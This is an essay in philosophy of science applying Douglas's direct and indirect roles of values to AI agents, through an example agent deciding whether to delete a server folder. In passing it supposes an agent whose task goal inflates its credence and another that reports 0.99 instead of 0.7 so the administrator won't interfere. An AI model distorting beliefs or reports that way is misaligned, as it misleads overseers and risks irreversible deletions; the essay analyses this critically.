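# Direct and indirect roles of values in AI agents that both believe and act

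## Douglas's distinction and the problem AI agents pose for it

Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, studies what part scientists' values may play when they decide what to conclude from their evidence. A value is a judgment about what is good, bad, important or harmful. Douglas distinguishes two roles. A value plays a direct role when it is a reason in itself for a choice or a conclusion. It plays an indirect role when it helps someone decide how much evidence is enough, given how bad it would be to be wrong. She allows both roles in much of science but forbids the direct role when scientists judge whether a claim is true.

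Douglas worked out this rule for human researchers. It also appeals for AI agents, software systems that gather information and then act on it with little supervision. We don't want such a system to hold a belief because the belief suits its goals. But the rule is much harder to apply to an agent than to state.

### The value-free ideal

Douglas set out to replace the value-free ideal. Her 2009 book defines it as the view that scientists should keep the evaluation and acceptance of results "as free as humanly possible of all social and ethical values" (quoted in Elliott, *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal*).

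The name "value-free ideal" is a little misleading, since its defenders never objected to a scientist choosing a topic because it matters to her or refusing an experiment because it is cruel. They also didn't object to preferring one theory to another for its simplicity, scope or explanatory power, which are called epistemic values because they concern knowledge. Douglas, in *Values in Science* (2016), traces the modern form of the ideal to a debate in the 1950s and says it amounts to a rule that scientists should use only epistemic values when making inferences. According to Elliott, most philosophers of science now reject the ideal.

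### The argument from inductive risk

The most damaging argument starts from the fact that a theory can be false even when strong evidence supports it. Douglas (2009), in *Science Wars and Policy Wars*, the opening chapter of her book, gives the example of the ether, the medium through which light supposedly travelled. Physicists accepted it almost universally in the late nineteenth century, but most of them had rejected it by 1920. Anyone judging a hypothesis therefore risks accepting a false one or rejecting a true one, which Carl Hempel named inductive risk in 1965. Brown (2024), in *Four Traditions in the History of Values in Science (1867-2000)*, finds the idea earlier in William James, who pointed out in 1896 that "believe truth" and "shun error" are different rules that a thinker has to balance.

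Philosophers still cite the short version of the argument from Rudner (1953), *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but no evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely, so someone has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.

Rudner compares two factory inspections, one testing the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient, and the other testing, from a sample, the hypothesis that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is not defective. A mistake about the drug could kill people, while a mistake about the buckles would only annoy customers. It would be strange to demand the same confidence in both cases, but facts about chemistry or metal don't explain why the drug hypothesis requires more.

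Statisticians face the same choice when they set a significance level, the cut-off at which they count a result as real. At a level of 5 per cent, about one test in twenty will show an effect where none exists. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, examines this choice in animal studies of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. Some animals develop cancer even without a dose, so the researchers must decide how large a difference between the dosed and undosed groups counts as an effect. With a stricter cut-off, they will clear more chemicals that cause cancer but condemn fewer that don't. Reducing both errors takes a better experiment, for instance one with more animals.

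The risk also arises well before anyone accepts or rejects a theory. In one dioxin study, specialists examined slides of rat livers by eye on three occasions over twelve years and disagreed about which showed malignant changes. Repeating the study with cultured tissue would have cost millions of dollars, as Douglas notes in *Values in Science*. Someone had to label each ambiguous slide, and could err by reporting a malignancy that wasn't there or by missing one that was.

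Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can assign a probability to each one and leave the decisions to others. Rudner had already argued that settling on a probability of *p* means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, which again requires a value judgment. That argument seems too quick, because a person can be 70 per cent confident of rain without first accepting a second claim about her own confidence. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but gives a new argument for Rudner's conclusion in the case where scientists must communicate their findings to policymakers. A computer program could come closer to carrying out Jeffrey's proposal than any scientist, because it can store a probability and pass it to another program that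 makes the decision, though a given AI agent may not work this way.

Isaac Levi held instead that scientists should follow shared canons of inference without regard to the social consequences of their work. Douglas answers that people act on what scientists tell them. A scientist who speaks with authority has the ordinary duty not to be reckless or negligent, and she cannot meet it if she ignores the consequences of being wrong. Philosophers can dispute whether software has duties, but the people who build and deploy it certainly do, so this part of the argument applies to AI agents with little change.

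### What each role means, and why one is forbidden

If values belong in science, something has to stop them from deciding the results. Douglas relies on the distinction between direct and indirect roles to do this, and she has worded it in more than one way.

Douglas (2000) says that a value plays a direct role when a scientist weighs the direct consequences of a course of action, and an indirect role when the scientist weighs the consequences of error. For example, experimenting on people without their consent is wrong because of what it does to them, however accurate the data, so the value behind that objection plays a direct role. Her 2009 book describes values in the direct role as "stand-alone reasons" for a choice. Douglas (2016) emphasizes the indirect role, in which values help determine whether the evidence is sufficient but add nothing to it. Elliott (2011), in *Direct and Indirect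 Roles for Values in Science*, finds three separate distinctions in her earlier wordings. Douglas later replies that the distinction is primarily a logical one, about what the value does in the reasoning, which is the sense used here.

Douglas justifies the ban in the 2009 book by writing, "Values are not evidence; wishing does not make it so." *Towards a Direct Role for Values in the Heart of Science* (Lewens 2025) takes this line as the core of her position. If a value could count in favour of a factual claim, preferring an outcome would be a reason to believe in it and disliking an outcome would be a reason to deny it, so science would no longer be a way of finding anything out.

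An example from Lewens shows the difference between the two roles. A scientist must judge whether a stretch of coastline will collapse within five years. A false alarm would needlessly uproot residents and disrupt tourism, while a missed collapse would injure people and destroy property. These harms are good reasons to consider carefully how much evidence to require before announcing a conclusion, but they have no bearing on how fast the sea is eroding the cliff.

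Another difference is that an indirect role shrinks as evidence comes in, because it exists only to manage uncertainty, and a scientist with conclusive evidence has no error left to worry about. A direct role need not shrink, since someone who believes the cliff is safe because he owns a hotel on it can go on believing it whatever a survey finds. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann have concluded from this that, given perfect evidence, Douglas would not object to the value-free ideal. Elliott, who reports their view, adds that one could read her as keeping a form of the ideal even when the evidence is imperfect, because she still bars social and ethical values from influencing judgments of how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis. That reading seems right, and this restriction is the part of the ideal that matters most for an AI agent.

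### The four-cell table

Douglas considers both roles in two kinds of research phase, external and internal. The external phases cover what to study, which methods are ethically acceptable and what to do with the results. The internal phases cover characterising data, interpreting evidence and accepting theories. Lewens sets out the combinations in a table, given here with brief explanations added.

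| | Direct role: the value is itself a reason | Indirect role: the value helps decide how much evidence is enough |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal phases** (what do the data show, is the claim true?) | Forbidden | Allowed |
| **External phases** (what to study, how to treat subjects, what to do with results?) | Allowed | Allowed |

The bottom left cell is open because the questions there are about what to do. Douglas's opening chapter puts the contrast in terms of desire: wanting something to be true does not make it so, but "desiring something is a good reason to pursue a course of action". The bottom right cell is less familiar. Lewens fills it with a researcher who thinks it probably acceptable to use a certain animal in studies of pain, but who forgoes the animal anyway because a moral mistake would be so grave. The top right cell holds the coastline and the drug. Only in the top left does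 a value answer a question on which it carries no information. (Lewens himself thinks the ban too broad for claims whose own terms are partly ethical.)

Lewens shows that the "phases" cannot be read as stretches of time, with external preparation first, then internal research, then external publication. A scientist who is still choosing a project already has to judge which hypotheses are too unlikely to pursue, which is an internal question. A scientist in the middle of an experiment may have to decide whether to destroy the animals on welfare grounds, which is an external one. Douglas has also drawn the line in different places. In 2000 she counted the choice of method among the internal stages, though she recognised ethical limits on it, while in 2016 she grouped it with the external decisions where values may act directly.

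It is safer to decide which roles values may play by looking at the question at hand. Values may play only an indirect role in answering what is the case, but they may play either a direct or an indirect role in answering what to do. No other approach works for an agent, because an agent switches between the two kinds of question many times during a single task.

### An agent's steps in the table

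An AI agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, updates its estimates of how things stand, plans, acts and reports to whoever is in charge. Its values, in the sense used here, are whatever its goals, rewards or instructions make it favour, whether or not the software cares about anything.

Suppose a company asks an agent to free up space on a server. The agent finds a very large folder and has to judge whether anyone still uses it. Douglas wrote about scientists, so we have to extend her table to cover the agent's steps, but most of the steps fit once we separate the factual part of each from the choice.

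| Step | Question of fact (indirect role only) | Question of choice (direct role allowed) |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | What does this access log show? | Which logs are worth opening? |
| Update | How likely is it that someone still uses the folder? | None |
| Plan | What would follow from deleting, archiving or leaving it? | Which of those outcomes is best? |
| Act | None | Delete, archive or leave? |
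| Report | Does the evidence support the statement "nobody was using it"? | What to mention, and to whom? |

Updating a belief is entirely internal. Choosing an action is external, like deciding what to study and how to treat subjects, and the company wants values to play a direct role there. If the agent archives the folder because an archive is recoverable, a value plays a direct role in the choice, which is acceptable. If the agent opens a second log before treating the folder as abandoned, because deletion is permanent, a value plays an indirect role, which is also acceptable. The agent breaks the rule when it raises its estimate that the folder is abandoned *because* an abandoned folder would let it finish the job.

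The reporting step is hard to classify as either belief or action. A report states what the agent believes, but Douglas insists that making a claim is an action, even for a scientist. An agent's report can also have consequences as large as those of a deletion. For example, an administrator who reads that nobody was using the folder may well delete the backup.

### One computation instead of many people

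In science, different people usually carry out these steps at different times. A pathologist reads the slides, someone else runs the statistics, a regulator sets the limit, and each leaves a record for the next. The separation is far from perfect, and Douglas herself complains that scientists take inductive risks that public decision-makers never hear about. Still, the steps are separate enough for others to recheck one on its own. When toxicologists disagreed about the rat livers, a later group could reread the same slides without knowing what result the regulator hoped for.

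An AI agent may have no such separation between its beliefs and its actions. If a language model drives the agent, the same network can read the access log and produce the command to delete the folder in one computation, and it need not keep a separate estimate of whether the folder is in use. An evaluator can ask for that estimate, but the answer and any written explanation are also outputs of the same network, shaped by the same training. An outsider can ordinarily judge the agent's beliefs only from what it does, including what it says.

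People are partly similar in this respect. Brown recounts how Charles Peirce, the founder of pragmatism, defined belief in the 1870s by its connection with action. On this definition, believing that it is raining means being ready to take an umbrella if one goes out and wants to stay dry. But the belief and the wish to stay dry are still separate, and an observer can't tell how strong either is just from seeing someone take an umbrella.

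Three terms help to distinguish them. A *credence* is a degree of belief, written as a probability between 0 and 1. *Acceptance* means treating a claim as true for the purpose of acting or reasoning, whatever one's exact credence. An *action threshold* is the credence above which acting is better than holding back, and it depends on how good or bad the possible outcomes are. Rudner's inspector might have a credence of 0.98 both that the buckles are sound and that the drug is safe. She ships the buckles but holds back the drug because the drug has a higher action threshold.

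In these terms, values in an indirect role change the threshold, while values in the forbidden direct role change the credence. This translation is a little rough, because Douglas mostly writes about which claims scientists may accept and announce, and Elliott reads her as concerned with acceptance as a basis for action. But she also holds that values should not dictate beliefs, and credence is the natural place to look for violations of that rule.

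Now suppose that the agent deletes the folder. It may have done so for one of three reasons. In the first case, the logs justified a credence of 0.99 that the folder was abandoned, and the agent had a suitably cautious threshold. In the second, the logs justified only 0.7, and the agent went ahead because its instructions gave almost no weight to lost files. Its belief matched the evidence but its values were bad, and the remedy would be to give lost files more weight. In the third, the logs justified 0.7, but the agent's goal of finishing the task raised its credence to 0.99. Only this third case breaks Douglas's rule, and giving lost files more weight would not fix it, because an agent with an inflated credence can clear a high threshold as easily as a low one. The delete command is the same in all three cases, and the agent may well report afterwards in each that nobody was using the folder.

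## Deciding what the rule forbids when belief leads straight to action

An agent breaks Douglas's rule if its goal raises its credence from 0.7 to 0.99. This assumes that her distinction between direct and indirect roles concerns what may change a credence, but philosophers have also drawn the distinction in other ways. Elliott separates three versions, which concern what can count as evidence, the difference between believing a claim and accepting it, and which consequences a scientist may consider. An agent that deletes folders can comply with one version while breaking another, so its designer has to choose which version it should follow.

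### Three ways to draw the line

Hempel held that a value judgment never adds to the evidence for a scientific hypothesis, but that choosing a rule for accepting hypotheses requires one. Elliott agrees that advancing egalitarian political goals does not make a biological hypothesis more likely to be true.

Strictly speaking, nobody can break this version of the rule, because a value cannot be evidence. But people can still treat a value as if it were evidence, and a program does the equivalent if it factors the reward for finishing a job into its estimate.

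Elliott considers the philosopher Helen Longino's objection that data support a hypothesis only against background assumptions, and that values can influence which assumptions scientists hold. For example, a log showing that nobody has opened the folder for a year supports the claim that it is abandoned only if people usually open the files they need more often than that. An agent that adopted this assumption because it makes jobs easier to finish would reach a convenient belief through apparently faultless reasoning. Elliott suggests applying the rule only to how evidence is assessed under a fixed set of assumptions. This keeps the rule logically sound, but an agent's designers should protect the assumptions from its goals as carefully as they protect the conclusions.

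The version based on attitudes lets values influence what someone accepts but not what she believes. L. Jonathan Cohen's 1992 book treats belief as a state people find themselves in, and acceptance as something they do with their aims in mind. For example, someone who finds a gun in a drawer may be nearly sure it is unloaded and still handle it as though it were loaded. Elliott and David Willmes later argued that debates about values in science would benefit from clearer distinctions between such attitudes.

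This version suits an agent fairly well. With a credence of 0.7 that the folder is abandoned, the agent can accept that claim when drafting a provisional plan and refuse to accept it when deciding whether to delete the folder. But Elliott warns that philosophers disagree about how belief and acceptance differ, and that acceptance probably comes in several kinds. A scientist may accept a theory as worth pursuing, for example, without accepting it as a basis for policy. Confusing these kinds could do real damage in an agent. If it writes "folder abandoned" in its notes as a planning assumption, it may later read the note as a finding and treat what it assumed for convenience as evidence. To prevent this, the agent would have to record its credence next to whatever it accepts.

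Douglas's wording about consequences is the hardest to apply to an agent. Under it, a scientist deciding whether to accept a claim may consider what will happen if she is wrong, but not the results she hopes to bring about if she is right. Elliott shows that these categories omit some consequences, such as the unexpected effects of accepting a true hypothesis, which are neither intended nor the result of error. He offers two repairs. The first would count values as indirect when they concern the consequences of error and direct otherwise. The second would count values as indirect when they concern consequences the scientist foresees but does not intend, and direct when they concern consequences she intends.

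If accepting that the folder is abandoned and deleting it were a single step, each repair would have to apply to the deletion too. Suppose the folder really is abandoned, but the law requires the company to keep its contents for seven years. Deleting it would be wrong even though the agent is right that nobody uses it. Under the first repair, the agent could consider only the consequences of error, so it would have to ignore the law. Under the second, it could consider the law but would have to ignore the space that the company asked it to free, because freeing space is the intended result. No company would want either agent, because a good choice takes account of every outcome that matters, each weighted by its probability.

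The boundary also treats the same storage space inconsistently. If the agent wrongly rejects the claim that a folder is abandoned and leaves it alone, the company goes without the space that deleting it would have freed. The agent may consider that space as a cost of error, but not as a benefit of a correct deletion.

Douglas could reply that choosing an action is an external matter, in which values may play a direct role, so she never meant to restrict the deletion. That is right, but the reply works only if we can separate the deletion from the judgment about the folder. If we can, Hempel's point about evidence is enough to rule out a direct role for values in the judgment.

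The rule requires scientists to ignore some consequences when they decide what to accept as a basis for action. Elliott traces this restriction partly to their special position in society, since people look to them for information that is fairly neutral between political, religious and ethical camps. The rest comes from the duty not to be reckless or negligent, on which Douglas bases her case. That duty does not require scientists to produce the best possible results. If they owed society a full cost-benefit analysis, as a consequentialist might hold, they would have to count every consequence, and the distinction between direct and indirect roles would no longer matter. A server agent does not have a scientist's public position, and the company wants the best result available. An agent that advised officials on toxic chemicals would be closer to Douglas's scientist, at least in its reports.

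Magnus (2021), in *The scope of inductive risk*, better distinguishes which consequences bear on believing a claim. Four values matter: how good or bad it would be to believe the claim, or not to believe it, if it is true and if it is false. How good or bad it would be for the claim to be true is irrelevant. For example, it is bad to have cancer, but good to believe that one has it if one does. On this account the server agent may consider what it would gain by treating the folder as abandoned *if* the folder is abandoned, which the consequences version ruled out. These four values can help an agent decide whether to take a claim as settled, but not whether its credence in the claim should be 0.7 or 0.9.

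Elliott himself moved away from the distinction. In *Douglas on Values* (2013), he finds that Douglas's proposal can be read in two ways, both with weaknesses, and turns to her less noticed remarks about the goals of scientific activity and the ethics of communicating about values. Lusk and Elliott also appeal to goals in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*. They propose judging scientific work by its adequacy for a purpose, which may include aims that philosophers have traditionally called non-epistemic.

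Thinking about goals can help an agent judge how good an estimate needs to be. A rough estimate of how often people use a folder may be adequate for archiving it but not for deleting it, and if the agent says so, its administrator can ask for a better one. But goals cannot replace a restriction on credences. If the agent's purpose is to finish the job, the most useful estimate may be whichever one lets it finish, unless that purpose already includes getting the facts right.

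### Whether accepting a hypothesis is an action

The dispute over acceptance is older than Douglas's distinction. C. West Churchman argued in 1948 that every scientific hypothesis is a possible course of action towards some end. On that view, accepting that a drug is safe is a practical decision, and values enter it as they enter any other. Rudner reached a similar conclusion by arguing that scientists must decide when evidence is strong enough. One of his examples was the Manhattan Project, whose scientists had to be confident enough that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. He wondered what probability they had required and whether anyone had asked them the question in that form.

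Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, used this reasoning to argue that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. If accepting a hypothesis depends on the consequences of error, a scientist cannot accept it once and for all, because the consequences depend on what other people will do with it. He imagines that tests on a sample make it fairly probable that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. That probability may be high enough for a vet who inoculates pet monkeys but too low for a doctor who inoculates children. If the scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis, her verdict will be wrong for one of them. The strictest standard would be too strict for every less dangerous use. If she gives them both the probability instead, each can make the right decision.

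An agent can face this problem within a single job. It may have to decide whether to archive the folder, whether to delete it and whether to tell the administrator that nobody uses it. It can base all three decisions on one credence that the folder is abandoned, but not on a flat verdict that it is.

Rudner argued that assigning a probability to a hypothesis means accepting a hypothesis about that probability. Jeffrey replied that scientists have no more business accepting hypotheses about probabilities than accepting any others. He admitted that his own view faced serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines the probability of hypotheses, which he did not have. It also looks nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a degree of confirmation.

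Rudner's argument matters for AI agents because it would make the credence itself depend partly on values. If settling on a credence of 0.7 is an acceptance, and every acceptance requires a value judgment, then whether the agent settles on 0.7 depends partly on how bad an error would be. In *For Values in Science*, Brown defends the argument as one half of a double regress. Downstream, the probability is uncertain, the probability of that probability is uncertain too, and so on without end. Upstream, the probability rests on many earlier judgments, each with its own risk of harmful error.

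The downstream regress is less of a problem for an agent's internal estimate than for a scientist's published one. If the agent cannot tell whether the evidence supports 0.6 or 0.8 and finds the two equally plausible, it can average them without accepting either figure: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7. Only the average matters for a single choice between deleting now and leaving the folder alone. The seriousness of a mistake may be a good reason to look for more evidence, but it is no reason to change the 0.7 before that evidence arrives. Once the agent *reports* the figure, it is in the same position as the scientist, because other people may rely on it.

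An agent's credence will usually have values somewhere in its history. Suppose the agent uses a tool that sorts log entries into visits by people and visits by automatic programs. Whoever set the tool's cut-off had to trade one kind of mistake against the other, and the agent inherits that trade-off. Magnus adds that such choices can reflect the values of institutions or experts from long ago, and borrows Per Wikman-Svahn's term "value inertia" for this. These values need not have acted as evidence, though, and an agent that knows how often the tool errs in each direction can allow for those errors.

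Brown also objects that Jeffrey's proposal leads to heavily hedged advice, which is less useful to the people who need it. This is a fair complaint about a report to an administrator, but it does not apply when one part of a program passes a number to another, because the number contains more information than a verdict would.

Isaac Levi tried to show that scientists can accept hypotheses without relying on their own values. His 1960 paper, reprinted as *Must the scientist make value judgements?* (1984), opposes both Rudner and the view that scientists should only assign probabilities. According to Audi's *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance* (1982), Levi's central criticism of Rudner is that someone can accept a hypothesis with no practical objective in mind, and so without choosing to act on it. A scientist still needs some minimum probability before she accepts a hypothesis,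 but the canons of scientific inference, rather than her preferences, could set that minimum. Levi left open whether the canons would set the same minimum for every investigator.

Audi supports the separation with Rudner's own drug example. A scientist may accept that the drug is not toxic, intend to test it further, and meanwhile refuse to support its general use.

An agent built on Levi's plan could keep a store of accepted facts and add any claim whose probability passed a fixed level, whatever the stakes. Audi describes a puzzle that shows the danger of this. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. Someone who accepts every claim with that probability will accept, for each ticket, that it will lose, while also believing that one will win. The same problem arises with 1,000 folders, exactly one of which is in use. An agent that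 accepts each folder as abandoned and deletes it is certain to delete the one in use. An agent that kept its credences could calculate that deleting all 1,000 folders, each with a 0.001 chance of being in use, has an expected loss of one live folder. Audi concludes that scientists should not use acceptance rules of this kind, and designers have the same reason to avoid them.

### If belief is a readiness to act

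Jeffrey and Levi both assume that a person has a belief, or a degree of belief, apart from what she does about it. Peirce's definition of belief suggests otherwise, as does the psychologist Alexander Bain's earlier definition, cited by Elliott, of belief as "that upon which a man is prepared to act". If these pragmatist definitions are right, it may be impossible to separate belief neatly from acceptance. This objection is especially pressing for an agent that goes straight from reading a log to issuing a delete command.

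Even for a pragmatist, the belief that the folder is abandoned is better identified with a pattern of choices than with a readiness to delete it now. That readiness depends on how much lost files matter, so if it were the belief, no rule could keep values out of it. Across many choices about the same folder, the agent might archive it, delete it if a backup existed, and refuse to delete it without one. A single credence of about 0.9 could explain all of this behaviour, given what the outcomes are worth. A belief identified with the whole pattern is still a readiness to act, but it can stay fixed while the payoffs change. Whether a given agent's choices form such a pattern is an empirical question.

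Jeffrey similarly treats bets as signs of belief. Someone who thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely to be thick as thin should be glad to bet $1 on thick ice at even odds. If she is of moderate means, she would be unwise to bet $1,000 on the same terms, because losing $1,000 may hurt her far more than a thousand times as much as losing $1. Her confidence about the ice is the same in both cases. Jeffrey compares betting odds to the height of a column of mercury, which is a reliable sign of temperature only within a certain range.

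A more recent challenge comes from philosophers such as Jason Stanley, who hold that what a person knows depends partly on what is at stake for her, a view called pragmatic encroachment. Two agents might read identical logs about identical folders and both assign a credence of 0.97 to their folder being abandoned, but only the first agent's folder has a backup. It seems natural to say that the first agent knows its folder is abandoned, but that the second doesn't know and should check again. Some philosophers think outright belief also depends on the stakes, because believing a claim involves being prepared to take it for granted, which can be unwise when the stakes are high.

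In its usual form, this view does not change credences. Both agents have a credence of 0.97, and the stakes only determine whether 0.97 is enough for knowledge or outright belief. In a more radical form, the stakes can affect the credence itself. Timothy Williamson holds that a person's evidence consists of what she knows. If he is right, and if higher stakes reduce what she knows, they also reduce her evidence and may change the probability she should assign. A designer can avoid this difficulty by defining the agent's evidence as the log entries it has read, since these stay the same whatever the stakes.

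Pragmatic encroachment affects how an evaluator should interpret an agent's words. If the agent writes "the folder is abandoned" when there is a backup and "the folder may be in use" when there isn't, it may only be following ordinary usage. But if it reports a probability of 0.97 that the folder is abandoned in the first case and 0.8 in the second, based on the same logs, it has changed a probability that only evidence should change.

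It is easy to mistake a reason to act for a reason to believe. Magnus discusses Barry Marshall, who suspected in the early 1980s that bacteria cause peptic ulcers, when the evidence was equivocal. With his research funding about to run out, Marshall swallowed a vial of the bacteria and fell ill, and he later shared a Nobel Prize. Magnus thinks Marshall's stakes led him to see more promise in the hypothesis than his colleagues did, and that both sides were being responsible. The stakes gave Marshall a reason to run the experiment, but no reason to think the hypothesis more probable, because his funding had no bearing on whether bacteria cause ulcers.

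### Prize independence

The restriction that survives these arguments is a restriction on credences, and the standard theory of rational choice makes it precise. According to that theory, an agent should choose the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*)

The sum runs over the possible states of the world *s*, where *p*(*s*) is the agent's credence in *s* and *u*(*a*, *s*) is how good the result of action *a* would be in that state. The credences and utilities are separate inputs. New evidence changes *p*, new payoffs change *u*, and a change in either can change the choice.

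Jeffrey's example is a skater deciding whether to try the ice on Lake Carnegie. She thinks it is four times as likely to hold as to break, so her credence that it will hold is 0.8. If skating is worth 1, getting wet is worth −1 and staying off the ice is worth 0, trying it has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, and she should go. If she has just recovered from pneumonia, so that getting wet is worth −10, the expected utility falls to 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, and she should stay off. Her credence should still be 0.8, because her illness does not affect the ice. But if she wanted to skate so badly that she persuaded herself the ice was 95 per cent likely to hold, she would calculate an expected utility of 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 and skate.

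She breaks a requirement we can call *prize independence*. If the payoffs change but the evidence does not, a credence should stay the same, though the choice may change.

The idea comes from the formal theory of bets. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage assumed that a person's preference for betting on one event over another does not depend on the size of the prize. Someone who would rather win $10 if it rains than if it snows should have the same preference when the prize is $1,000. Otherwise we could not tell from her bets which event she thinks more likely.

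In 1963, Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann published another construction that uses a device with known chances, such as a roulette wheel. The skater chooses between winning a prize if the ice holds and winning the same prize with probability *q* on the wheel. Her credence that the ice will hold is the value of *q* at which she has no preference. Prize independence means that this value is the same whether the prize is a coffee or a car. The prize must be worth the same to her whether or not the ice holds, so skates would be unsuitable.

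Savage, Anscombe and Aumann derived a person's probabilities from that person's preferences. Applying the requirement to an estimate inside a computer program is a natural extension of their work. The agent violates prize independence if raising the reward for clearing the server, without changing the logs, increases its credence in "abandoned".

The requirement excludes fearful beliefs as well as hopeful ones. Jeffrey discusses the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, under which a person minimises the greatest risk she could face. Wald proved that, under weak conditions, this produces the same choice as maximising expected utility with the least favourable starting probabilities. Which probabilities are least favourable depends on what she stands to lose, so a person who follows the rule acts as though the world were arranged to match her fears. Jeffrey grants that extreme caution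 is sometimes sensible, but rejects minimax as a general rule. A designer who wants a cautious agent can increase the penalty for lost files in its payoffs without changing its estimates. An agent that is cautious because it overestimates how many folders are in use will mislead an administrator who wants to know how many disks to buy.

The designer might answer that inflated estimates are worth having if they prevent accidents. Sheykh Rezaee and Bikaraan-Behesht (2023) offer a useful reply in *Value-Free Ideal Is an Epistemic Ideal*, although they are defending the value-free ideal, not prize independence. They argue that practical and ethical drawbacks cannot refute an ideal whose goal is objectivity. Such drawbacks show only that the ideal conflicts with other things we want, which should sometimes take priority. This argument seems less convincing against Douglas, who was asking how scientists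 ought to behave all things considered, but it works well for credences, because a distorted estimate is still wrong even if it prevents an accident and the designer was right to distort it.

Stephen John distinguishes wishful thinking from wishful speaking, which is asserting something because it is useful rather than because one believes it. An agent could form a credence of 0.7 without considering the payoffs and still report 0.99 so that the administrator won't interfere. Designers therefore have to apply the requirement to the numbers an agent reports as well as to any it stores.

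Prize independence requires the evidence to stay the same, but a change in payoffs can itself be evidence. Suppose the company doubles the penalty for lost files. It may have done so because someone complained about files missing from that folder. The new penalty would then be evidence that the folder is in use, and should lower the agent's credence that it is abandoned. A higher penalty may also lead the agent to open more logs, and what it finds there may change its credence. Neither change violates prize independence, because in both cases the agent has new evidence.

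A credence can also ignore the payoffs and still be wrong. A program that gave every folder a 0.99 probability of being abandoned, whatever the logs showed, would satisfy prize independence, and so would an agent that misread the dates. A harder case is an agent whose training rewarded finished jobs so heavily that it now overestimates, by the same amount in every task, how many folders are abandoned. A value produced that error, and Douglas wants to exclude this sort of error, but changing the payoffs of today's task would not reveal it. Elliott doubts that scientists can reliably detect such influences even in themselves. To find this one, someone would have to compare the agent's estimates with which folders had actually been abandoned.

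## Which claims the rule covers

Whether anybody still uses a folder is a factual question, so an agent's goals should not influence its answer. But agents also have to judge whether a request is harmful, whether a command is safe and whether a task lies within their authority. They cannot make these judgments without relying partly on values.

### Mixed claims

Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls a hypothesis mixed if it is an empirical claim about a causal or statistical relation and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgment. (A prudential judgment concerns what is good for a person.) One example is "long commutes are associated with lower well-being". Researchers can time a commute, but they can't measure well-being until they decide what it is for a life to go well. Some psychologists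 measure the balance of pleasant over unpleasant emotions. Others ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, or look for good functioning, which includes competence and a sense of meaning.

Researchers' choice of well-being measure limits what they can find. A life-satisfaction questionnaire can't show that life is going well for someone who constantly complains, and a measure of emotions can't show this for a tortured artist, however strongly she endorses her life.

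The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought that scientists could keep such judgments out of their work, and a natural way to do so is to make claims conditional. A scientist can say "If well-being is life satisfaction, then long commutes reduce it" without adopting a view of the good life. Alexandrova objects that someone still has to choose which conditions to study. Ordinary people disagree about well-being, and there are too many theories of it to test them all. Leaving the choice to philosophers won't work well either, because similar choices recur throughout the research and because scientists learn about values from facts. Developmental psychologists, for example, think attachment is crucial to a child's well-being partly because they know how orphans fare in institutions.

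This is a good argument against banning mixed claims from science, though Lewens notes that it has not convinced everyone. The conditional form is still useful because an agent that records which standard it applied lets other people tell the facts from the value judgment, even though somebody had to choose the standard.

Alexandrova names two dangers of mixed claims. *Imposition* occurs when researchers use a standard that the people they study have good reason to reject, and *inattention* occurs when they don't notice they are using one. She recommends making the value judgments explicit, checking whether the results survive disagreement about them, and consulting the people concerned. A summary of her work, *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, adds that the field's legitimacy depends on making these judgments openly and inclusively rather than on getting well-being "right".

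### Lewens's argument that values can support a claim

Lewens uses mixed claims to argue that Douglas's ban is too broad. He starts from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's point that ethical reasoning has its own standards and need not be wishful thinking. Someone who defends the use of rats in a drug study can appeal to how many people the drug would help or how little the rats would suffer, but not to the researchers' need to relieve their boredom, which has no bearing on whether the study is justified. If part of a scientific claim is ethical, a good ethical argument should be able to support that part. For example, the claim "Happiness is not always conducive to well-being" needs both evidence about happy people and an argument for one conception of well-being over the others.

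Lewens considers the reply, on Douglas's behalf, that values may help define a term, but only evidence can then settle whether something meets the definition. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Public Health England counted any death after a positive test as a Covid death. Its daily reports later counted only deaths within 28 days of a positive test. Officials had chosen the broader definition to avoid underestimating deaths, so they had judged undercounting the worse mistake. But once they had chosen it, only the records could show whether there had been thirty Covid deaths in a month.

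Lewens answers that defending a definition is sometimes the scientific work itself. In 2012 Richard Frankham and colleagues asked which concept of species conservation biologists should use. Under the diagnostic phylogenetic concept, a population is a species if its members share a line of descent and biologists can tell them apart from other populations. Small, isolated populations tend to become distinguishable by chance, so they get classified as separate species. That discourages conservationists from crossing them, even when they suffer from inbreeding. A concept that lumps too many populations together encourages crosses between animals so different that their offspring cope badly. Frankham and colleagues recommended the biological species concept, which groups organisms that can breed with each other, because it avoids both dangers better. The benefit to conservation was both their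 motive for the study and part of their argument for this concept.

This example shows that values can play a direct role in scientific work, but it gives little reason to relax the rule for an agent. Which concept conservationists should use is a question about what to do, and values may play a direct role in answering it. Frankham's argument also relies on factual claims, such as that small populations are prone to inbreeding, and wanting to save a species is no evidence for those. Douglas's more recent wording, which Lewens quotes, already allows values a direct role in choosing the concept, because it excludes only normative support for *descriptive* claims. Lewens leaves open whether values could ever support a purely descriptive claim, but he gives no example in which they do.

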